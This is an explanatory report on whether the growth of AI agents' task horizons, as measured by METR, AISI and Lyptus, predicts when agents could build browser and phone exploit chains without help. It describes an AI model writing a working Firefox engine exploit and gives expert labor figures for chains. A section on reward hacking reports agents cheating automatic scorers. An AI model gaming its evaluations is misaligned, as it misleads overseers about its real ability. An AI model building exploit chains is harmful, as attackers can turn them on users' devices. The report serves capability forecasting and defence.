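# Does growth in AI task horizons predict autonomous exploit chain development?

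## What a task horizon measures and what an exploit chain is

A task horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through a task in many steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the longest horizon in November 2026 was about a human working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

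An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to do something forbidden, such as running an attacker's program. An exploit chain combines several exploits to get through every layer of protection between, say, a web page and the operating system underneath the browser. Experts have traditionally needed weeks or months to build one against a modern browser or phone. AI task horizons keep doubling, which seems to imply that agents will build chains by themselves once their horizons are as long as the job. Whether that follows depends on what a task horizon and the time experts need each mean.

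### How METR obtains a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without losing any functions. The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they did the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length.

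Some task lengths are estimates. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' judgment instead. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of its task lengths as expert estimates. Human times are scarcest for the longer tasks, where a forecast about exploit chains needs them most. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note on the limits of its method that most of these tasks have no timed human runs.

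Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length, separately for each agent:

p = 1/(1 + (L/H)^b)

Here p is the predicted probability of success, L is the task's length in human time, H is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, p is 1/2 whatever the value of b, which is why H is the 50% horizon. Zhao (2026) gives the curve in this form in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR writes it equivalently as a logistic function of log H minus log L. The curve is strictly log-logistic, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, and has the familiar S-shape only when the time axis is logarithmic. Only the ratio of L to H matters, so in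 this model doubling a task's length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount whether the length goes from one hour to two or from 50 to 100.

METR published a close analysis of the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon a little over one hour, which together imply a b of about 0.6. For a task of 1.2 hours, L/H is 0.1, and 0.1 to the power 0.6 is about 0.25, so p is 1/1.25, or 80%. For a task of 120 hours, L/H is 10, and 10 to the power 0.6 is about 4, so p is 1/5, or 20%. If the horizon doubles to 24 hours with the same b, the prediction for the 120-hour task rises to only about 28%. On a curve this shallow, the predicted success rate for a task rises gradually as the horizon grows, with no sudden jump when the horizon reaches the task's length.

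The 20% is uncertain because it depends heavily on b. Setting b to 1 instead of 0.6 lowers the figure for the same task to 9%, and the data give little basis for choosing between such values at that length. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its own modelling assumptions, notes that no task in the suite ran over 30 hours, so the curve was poorly constrained for long tasks. Short tasks also had a surprisingly large effect on the horizon. When METR refitted the Opus 4.6 curve as though the model had never failed a task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with that record would be strictly better than the real one. This happened because occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the original curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. METR has since added tasks with much longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's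 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These help constrain the curve for long tasks, but their lengths are again estimates.

### What a horizon is not

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, in units of human time, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The most common misreading is that an agent with a one-week horizon can run unattended for a week. An agent could have a long horizon but short runs, or run for days on something despite having a short horizon.

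A collection of small tasks doesn't count as a long task either. METR wants each task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By this rule, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching an enormous text for a few hidden sentences doesn't qualify either, because many people (or many copies of a model) could each search a portion. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Exploit development involves both kinds of work. Several people can search different parts of a large program for flaws, but turning one flaw into a working exploit is much more like debugging.

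A 50% success rate could also mean either that an agent solves the same half of all two-hour tasks every time or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's data fall in between. An agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon length, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The "expert" in the definition has general skill but no prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour task in METR's sense may therefore be a ten-minute task for someone who has worked on the code for years, so a veteran browser researcher's figure for exploit labor is not directly comparable with a METR task horizon.

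### Why an attacker needs several flaws

A web page contains code written by a stranger, and the browser has to run it. The part of the browser that does so is large and complicated, and its makers plan on the assumption that it contains flaws they have not found. They therefore put it in a sandbox, a boundary that confines a program so that taking it over does not give access to the rest of the device. Phone makers confine every app in a similar way. One flaw then buys an attacker only the permissions of the component that contains it. A plain path from a web page to control of a phone looks like this:

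1. The victim opens the page. A flaw in the code that processes web pages lets the attacker run a program on the phone, but inside the sandbox, where it cannot open the victim's files or read other apps' data.
2. A flaw in a more privileged component, on the far side of the sandbox boundary, lets the attacker out. The attacker now has about the same permissions as the browser, which on a phone is still just one app among many.
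3. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, removes the limits that remain.

Each numbered item is a link, meaning one exploited vulnerability that crosses one security boundary. An exploit chain joins the links so that each starts where the previous one ended. Some paths are shorter. For example, an attacker with a kernel flaw that is reachable from inside the sandbox needs two links instead of three. If any link is missing, the chain fails and the attacker gets no further than the last working link allows.

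A stage is smaller than a link. Getting through a single boundary usually takes several steps, such as triggering the flaw reliably, gaining control of memory and then running a chosen program, and these steps are the link's stages. An AI system can get through every stage of one link and still be some way from a chain. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude Opus 4.6 had written a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages. The exploit read a secret file and wrote out a copy, which the program under attack should never have allowed. But the target was a stripped-down version of the engine outside the browser, with no sandbox around it, so Claude had built one link and there was no next boundary to cross. Ben Asher and colleagues said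 that Claude was not yet writing "full-chain" exploits, their term for ones that combine several vulnerabilities to escape the sandbox.

"Autonomous" means that no human steers the work after the first instruction. In the same experiment, Claude had a virtual machine and an automatic verifier that checked whether the exploit worked, neither of which counts as steering. Ben Asher and colleagues also gave Claude the vulnerabilities at the start and varied the hints in its instructions across roughly 350 attempts. An agent given this help can still be fully autonomous, but it does less of the work than one that starts with only a browser and a goal and has to find the flaw itself.

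### The inference and its assumptions

With the terms in place, the argument is short:

1. The 50% horizon of the best agents grows exponentially, and will go on doing so.
2. Building an exploit chain takes a human expert a known amount of time.
3. So agents will build exploit chains autonomously at about the date when the horizon reaches that amount of time.

Kwa and colleagues reasoned the same way about ordinary software in asking when the horizon would reach 167 hours, one month of human work. However, the conclusion follows from the premises only if all of the following hold.

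- The measured horizon is a sound starting point. Individual values are uncertain by a factor of two or more. The growth rate looks sturdier: ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the human times as uncertain and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%.
- The estimate of exploit labor uses the same clock as METR's task lengths, which means a skilled newcomer's time on successful attempts. A veteran's time is too short for this clock, while a total that includes the hours spent on failed attempts is too long for it, so the two errors pull in opposite directions.
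- The trend continues as far as the length of a chain, and a doubling means the same thing there. Nguyen and Fithian found that it has not always meant the same thing so far. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much easier gain than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason in principle why longer tasks should keep to the roughly straight relationship between (log) human time and difficulty that holds over most of the present range.
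- A chain counts as one long task. It may not, if the work has many checkpoints, meaning intermediate results that an agent can verify, save and build on without redoing what came before. Checkpoints are different from the independent pieces in METR's rule, because the work after a checkpoint still depends on the work before it and has to wait for it. But if they are frequent, the length that matters could be the longest stretch between two of them, and chains would arrive well ahead of the simple projection.
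- Agents can sustain the effort. A horizon curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and as Zhao points out, the data never include the same task at two lengths. The curve therefore cannot show by itself whether an agent gets more or less likely to fail as one long piece of work goes on.
- Skill at METR's tasks carries over to exploits. Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, though about the same for mathematics. Cybersecurity is part of the METR suite, which is some reason for optimism about the fit, but a general software horizon could still run ahead of exploit skill or behind it.
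- Half is the right success rate to wait for. An attacker can try many times and needs one working chain. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, 350 of them would give about a 97% chance of at least one success, at a point when the 50% horizon was still far short of the task. Attempts are not independent, however. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system tried the same METR task repeatedly, the results were unanimous 83% of the time, against about 60% if each run had been a fresh draw. Retries help a good deal with tasks an agent sometimes manages, and very little with the ones it cannot do.

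## Choosing which horizon measurement to start from

A projection needs a starting horizon and a doubling time, and three organisations have published figures that could supply them. METR measures software work in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measure offensive security, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. For Claude Opus 4.6 alone, the published horizons are about 12 hours, about three hours and a little over one hour. At the recent pace of progress, starting from the lowest instead of the highest would delay the projected date by more than a year.

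The three numbers answer different questions. They vary with the kind of task, the success rate and the token budget, which is the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

### METR's horizon for software in general

For most of 2026, METR's published horizons came from Time Horizon 1.1, the suite of 228 tasks already described. METR gives each new model six independent runs at every task, within a token and time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. In effect, it tries to choose a budget that doesn't hold the model back, so the budget may differ between models.

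In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on this suite, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours". METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

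The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. METR computes them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve, so they mostly measure how much the horizon estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

METR's doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, or 4.2 months, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert. Growth over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 was slower, at a little less than two doublings a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) provides a test of which rate to trust. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, calculated that the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and put the 80th percentile at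 about 40 hours. By November the longest horizon was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, so a forecast from the long-run rate would have been too low by about half. One year is a weak test, but it favours the recent rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* presents the November figure alongside a new METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal takes the figure of a working week from The Information, which named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks of that length. This is the most current general figure, though it is a round number.

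METR's update also covered work that a computer cannot easily score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on real work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks. Exploit development mostly resembles the work that models do better on, because a program can check whether an exploit works. Deciding which of several flaws deserves weeks of effort is harder to score, and the well-specified tasks used to measure a horizon involve few decisions of that sort.

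### Two horizons for offensive security

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained security tasks. The agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and attacking websites. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few human timings for those six.

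AISI concentrates on the 80% horizon and gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024. A horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one.

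The February estimate comes from a small number of models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI dropped them one at a time. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations use different tasks and different human timings, so the similar doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months are decent evidence that security skill has been growing at about the same rate as software skill. They don't show whether the two horizons are the same length.

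The Lyptus study grew out of earlier work by Sean Peters. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes how Peters applied METR's method to five security benchmarks in June 2025. The best models then had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the doubling time was about five months. Peters listed the single-shot evaluations among that work's limitations and set out to extend it with Jack Payne.

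For the newer study, Lyptus tested ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with two million tokens.

Drawing a line from Peters's six minutes to these three hours would be a mistake. The increase is a factor of 30, or about five doublings, between models some eight months apart. That would mean a doubling every seven weeks, about three times as fast as either study found within its own data. Most of the jump must come from differences in the tasks, the human timings and how the models were run. A starting value and a doubling time from the same study at least share these conditions.

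### How the success rate changes the starting value

The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate. For 80%, the formula is:

H₈₀ = H × (1/4)^(1/b)

As before, H is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When b is 0.6, as it is for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. If b were 1, it would be a quarter.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the choice between them shifts a projected date by a roughly constant amount without changing the growth rate. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, it needs 3.3 doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length, which takes about 14 months at 4.2 months per doubling. If it is a quarter, it needs two doublings, which take between eight and nine months.

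An attacker who can tolerate many failed attempts might care more about a 10% horizon. The same formula gives one, but the result is nearly worthless because it is far outside the range of the task suite, which had no task over 30 hours when METR made the fits. For Opus 4.6 with b at 0.6, the formula gives about 470 hours. One of METR's alternative fits, with a 50% horizon just under eight hours and a steeper slope, gives about 110 hours. A forecaster who wants to allow for retries should start from the 50% horizon and adjust for retries separately.

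### How the token budget changes it

The horizon Lyptus measures is much longer when the model can use more tokens. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts it at 10.5 hours with ten million. Five times as many tokens made the horizon 3.4 times as long. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

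However, some of the gain may come from retrying tasks rather than from the larger budget. GPT-5.3 Codex received the larger budget only on tasks it had failed, and its earlier successes were kept. An agent that succeeds at a task only some of the time will score higher after retrying its failures, even with no extra tokens. A clean comparison would rerun every task at ten million tokens. Until then, 10.5 hours is best treated as a high estimate for that model and budget.

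AISI's results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI keeps the cap because models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on computer networks, and expects that more would have helped.

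A fixed token cap makes it possible to compare models over time, but it leaves out part of the trend, since AISI finds that recent models gain more from larger budgets than earlier ones did. For an attacker willing to pay for more tokens, the horizon is probably longer than the capped figure and growing faster.

The budget also complicates the comparison between software and security. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks and about three on Lyptus's, which looks like a fourfold penalty for security work. But METR tries to give a model enough tokens, while Lyptus's three hours comes with a cap that evidently held GPT-5.3 Codex back. With ten million tokens that model's security horizon came close to the 12 hours METR found for Opus 4.6 on software. The true penalty for security could be anywhere from about four to almost nothing. (It could be larger for exploit chains in particular,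 which are much harder than most security tasks.)

### What happens when models outgrow the tasks

A horizon is easiest to measure when the suite contains many tasks that the model fails. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't, so that it can set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks for setting an upper bound. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

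METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, although METR had recently enlarged it. When Mythos Preview arrived, only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token cap. If it could do only 70% of all security tasks of that length, it would still have about a 12% chance of being able to do six picked at random (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). So a perfect score on six tasks cannot rule out an 80% horizon shorter than those tasks. It also sets no upper limit, since a model with a one-month horizon would get the same score. AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore extend far upwards.

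Uncertainty in the starting horizon becomes uncertainty in the forecast date. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 12.5 times the bottom, which is about 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at 4.2 months per doubling. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower but still spans about 11 months. Either model's starting value is far too imprecise to support a forecast that names a single month.

The ranking of models is less uncertain than the wide intervals around their horizons imply. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of the measurements, a reply on METR's behalf conceded that the intervals were large and that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem". But it pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which all the models share. If the suite is unusually easy, every model's horizon is too long, but the differences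 between models remain. For the same reason, a doubling time can be fairly reliable even when the horizons used to calculate it are not.

METR also has not measured every recent model. In the spring of 2026, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. The longest published horizon can therefore be shorter than the best public model's horizon, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

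### How the fitted curve and the task lengths affect the result

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 depends on analysis choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. METR had already corrected a mistake in March 2026, a term in the fitting procedure that made all the curves too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so figures published before 3 March 2026 may be too high.

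METR then refitted the data in several other ways. One version gave every model the same slope, and another assumed that a model fails one time in 200 even on trivial tasks. Others dropped the S-shaped curve and averaged success rates over tasks of similar length. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version with a shared slope best predicted results on groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fit.

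A handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from zero to 100%. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considered the successes legitimate. For other models, leaving out the public tasks usually changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

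Errors in the human times are another problem. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the highest exam scores tend to include some good luck. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

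METR estimated the size of the effect by adding extra random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to a suite with no error. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. Using the shared slope as well gave 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. The 50% horizon is then five or six times the 80% horizon, down from ten times. METR considers the extrapolation very uncertain because adding the same amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

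Some corrections raise the horizon. People who gave up on a task would often have needed longer, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for their failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also distort the doubling time.

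The November figure can be used to roughly check these values. Working back nine months from 40 hours, at one doubling every 3.6 to 4.2 months, gives a best horizon of about seven to nine hours in February 2026. That is closer to METR's adjusted values for Opus 4.6 than to the original 12 hours. The check is rough because METR changed the suite in between and 40 hours is only an approximation of a working week. Still, a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 would do better with eight hours than with 12.

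### Successes that should not have counted

An agent can satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the work, for instance by finding a shortcut that the task's designer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A modest amount of cheating on long tasks can double the measured horizon, because the success curve is so shallow. Suppose an agent appears to succeed on 60% of tasks of a certain length, but one in six of those successes came from cheating. Its real success rate is 50%, so that length is its true 50% horizon. On a curve with b at 0.6, however, the apparent 60% would imply a 50% horizon about twice as long.

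Before it publishes, METR uses keyword searches, language models and manual checks to flag runs that may have cheated. Several people then review those runs and correct the scores. Even with this review, METR said in June 2026 that it could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case that Metavert describes under the heading of cheating. Undetected cheating makes a horizon overstate a model's ability to develop exploit chains, because a trick that fools a scorer does not compromise a real browser. A horizon from an evaluator who does not review long successes should therefore be discounted.

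### Which figure suits which forecast

For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the best general starting point is METR's horizon of one working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It reflects current models and a suite with longer tasks. The doubling times from AISI (4.7 months) and Lyptus (5.7 months) are reasonable for slower forecasts, particularly for a reader who doubts that security skill has kept up with general ability.

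A security-specific forecast has to update an older measurement. Lyptus's results are for models from February 2026. Nine months of growth at Lyptus's own doubling time would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about nine for low-budget attempts, and from 10.5 hours to about 31 for high-budget ones. The 31-hour figure is close to METR's figure of a working week, even though the two come from different tasks and different human experts. Both updated Lyptus figures may be too low, given how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend in the meantime.

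The 50% horizon suits a forecast of when an agent could first build a chain in a handful of attempts. For forecasting when agents will do so dependably, for example as a routine service for a security team, the 80% horizon is a better fit. Dividing 40 hours by a factor between four and ten gives a current 80% horizon of roughly four to ten hours. AISI's 16-minute figure is too old to use as a starting value, but its series is the best for tracking how security skill grows at a fixed budget.

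| Measurement | Human times | Token budget | Latest usable value | Doubling time | Forecast it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 update, general tasks | Estimates for the longest tasks | Not fixed | About 40 hours | 3.6 months | First autonomous chain, starting from current models |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, 50% | Mostly timed professionals | Meant to be sufficient | Opus 4.6: 12 hours (5.3–66); Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours (8.5–55) | 4.2 months since 2023 | Testing a method against models from early 2026 |
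| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, 80% | Same | Same | Opus 4.6: a little over 1 hour | 4.0–4.2 months since late 2024, by AISI's calculation | Dependable chain-building |
| AISI, security tasks, 80% | Over a third timed | 2.5 million | Sonnet 4.5: 16 minutes; newest models at the ceiling | 4.7 months (earlier estimate: 8) | Growth of security skill at a fixed budget |
| Lyptus, security tasks, 50% | Ten professional experts | 2 million | About 3 hours, February 2026 models | 5.7 months since 2024 | Cheap attempts |
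| Lyptus, failed tasks rerun, 50% | Same | 10 million | GPT-5.3 Codex: 10.5 hours | No separate estimate | Well-funded attempts |

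## Estimating the expert labor in an exploit chain

Published accounts of how long skilled people take to build an exploit chain range from about 440 person-hours to more than 6,000. The highest figure is 14 times the lowest, so the choice of labor estimate can move a projected date about as much as the uncertainty in METR's horizon for Opus 4.6. Much of the gap exists because the accounts cover different work. Some leave out the search for flaws, others cover only one link in the chain, and none measures people's time the way METR does.

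The conversions below assume a working week of 40 hours and a month of 173. (Kwa and colleagues' month of 167 hours would lower the monthly figures by about 4%.)

### Whole chains

The highest estimate comes from Dolan-Gavitt (2026), a researcher at XBOW, a security company that uses AI agents to find and exploit flaws. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt wrote that before language models, a full chain against Google's Chrome browser would have taken a team of four about six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months, or roughly 4,200 to 6,200 hours if all four worked full time.

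This estimate is an experienced person's general judgement. It has no breakdown and isn't based on a particular project. XBOW also benefits from a high estimate, because Dolan-Gavitt was contrasting it with the six days XBOW had just taken to build a Chrome chain using AI.

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, kept a much better record. In January 2026, it itemised the work on an exploit chain against the Pixel 9, a Google phone (Project Zero, 2026). The chain needs only two flaws to get from an audio message, which the victim doesn't have to open, to control of the kernel. Exploiting the first flaw took eight person-weeks, and a basic working exploit for the second took three weeks. If one person did the second part, the total is 11 person-weeks, or 440 hours.

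Project Zero also has an interest, since it wants phone makers to invest more in security, and it stressed how little work this chain took. But its 440 hours is stronger evidence than XBOW's figure because Project Zero was reporting on work its own staff had just finished.

Some older figures come from Pwn2Own, a contest that awards prizes for demonstrating zero-day exploits against fully updated products. In 2012, the French firm VUPEN broke both Internet Explorer 9 and Chrome at the contest. According to SiliconANGLE's *IE 9, Firefox 10 and Chrome 17 Hacked at Pwn2Own* (2012), two researchers spent six weeks on the Internet Explorer chain, or 480 hours in total if each worked 40 hours a week. The security news site HITB (2012) also reported about six weeks for the Chrome chain, including the time to find the two flaws, but did not give the size of the team. If both reports describe the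 same six weeks, each chain took less time than reported.

VUPEN sold exploits to governments, so a short development time was good advertising. XBOW had the opposite incentive, and the two firms' figures for browser chains differ by a factor of about ten. Part of that difference is probably real, since VUPEN needed two flaws to get out of Chrome in 2012 and XBOW needed three in 2026. The increase is due to Chrome now running web page code inside two nested sandboxes, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) explains. Each layer has also had 14 more years of hardening. We can't tell from these accounts how much of the remaining difference is salesmanship.

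### Single exploits

The largest dataset covers single exploits. It comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), in which the research organisation RAND studied 207 exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them, from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from one private group, which RAND describes as a proxy for a nation-state. More than 70% of them took 31 days or less to develop, and RAND put the median at 22 days, counted from when the group found the vulnerability. Excluding weekends, 22 days is about 125 hours of work for one person.

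It would be tempting to multiply by the number of links. Three links at 125 hours each come to 375 hours, which is less than Project Zero spent on two. The multiplication goes wrong in several ways:

- RAND worked from dates, so it measured elapsed time. The group may have had several people on one exploit, or one person on several.
- The group did not exploit every vulnerability it found, and the median leaves out the ones it never got working.
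- Only 25 of the exploits were client-side, the class that would include an attack on a browser. Many of the others were probably easier, and all of them predate the defences of the past decade.
- Joining the links takes work of its own. VUPEN's co-founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said of the Internet Explorer chain that having to combine many vulnerabilities "takes a longer time".

Ablon also cautions that the results generalise only to similar datasets. They are useful mainly as a lower bound for one link.

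A single link can take far more work. Beer (2020), a Project Zero researcher, spent six months working alone on an exploit that could take over any iPhone within radio range. According to Beer's description, quoted by the security company Bitdefender, the exploit used just one vulnerability. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, more than twice as long as Project Zero's two links took. The true number may be lower, because Beer was working from a bedroom during lockdown with children around.

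Contestants' estimates vary just as widely. In *The Layman's Guide to Zero-Day Engineering*, a conference talk on a chain that the security firm RET2 Systems built for Pwn2Own 2018, Gaasedelen said that a zero-day can take anything from two days to two weeks or a month, and that studying and exploiting a new target may take three and a half months or even six. Gaasedelen added that there is no upper limit, since the flaws an attacker needs might not exist in the software.

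| Source | Work | Reported effort | Person-hours | Includes finding the flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan-Gavitt | Chrome chain before language models | Four people, 6–9 months | 4,200–6,200 | Presumably |
| Project Zero | Pixel 9 chain, two links | 8 person-weeks plus 3 weeks | 440 | No |
| SiliconANGLE | Internet Explorer 9 chain, 2012 | Two people, 6 weeks | 480 | Not stated |
| Beer | iPhone exploit, one link | One person, 6 months | Up to 1,040 | Not stated |
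| Ablon | Single exploits, 2002–2016 | Over 70% within 31 days | Up to about 180 for one person | No |

### Finding the flaws

An agent may receive the flaws at the start, as Claude did in the Firefox experiment, or have to find them. For the Pixel 9 chain, including the search and the preparation for it raises the total from 440 hours to about 750, counting one person throughout. One Project Zero researcher found the first flaw in less than two days, and another found the second in less than a day. But the team had spent roughly three weeks preparing to study the audio software and four weeks building a tool for analysing drivers, the kind of component that contained the second flaw.

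Even the 750 figure omits some labor. It excludes Project Zero's earlier reviews of other audio software, which had mixed results, and the time of other participants in the week-long team event during which the first discovery came. However, much of the preparation was one-time work that the team expects to benefit later projects.

Search times vary too much for any single figure to be reliable. RET2 Systems (2018) needed about two weeks of automated testing to find its first flaw in Apple's Safari browser, but less than 24 hours to find the flaw it would use to escape the sandbox. The second flaw was very hard to exploit, so finding it quickly saved little labor overall. Adding up only discovery times would badly underestimate the labor in a chain like this one.

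### How well the target is defended

Two of the Pixel 9's protections did not work as documented. Project Zero estimated that if they had, the first would have added at least a person-month to eight of the person-weeks spent on exploit work, and the second would have added about six weeks to the other three. These additions total roughly 410 hours and would raise the exploit work from 440 hours to 850. Including search and preparation, the total would be about 1,160 hours.

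Project Zero also said that it might not have pursued the second flaw if exploiting it had taken six weeks longer. Published accounts therefore overrepresent chains that require less labor, because teams tend to drop the more laborious ones before they have anything to publish.

Adapting a chain to a similar device also takes much less expert labor than building the first one. When Project Zero (2026) later moved the chain to the next phone, the Pixel 10, it found that adapting the first exploit was "fairly straightforward". Forecasts about new chains should therefore use the labor needed for a first build, but a much smaller estimate is appropriate for forecasting how quickly attackers could cover many similar devices.

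### Dead ends and abandoned attempts

Exploit developers lose a lot of time to ideas that fail. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports that one competing team spent three weeks on a failed approach to attacking a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines separate from the computer running them. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours per person, more than a quarter of Project Zero's 440 hours.

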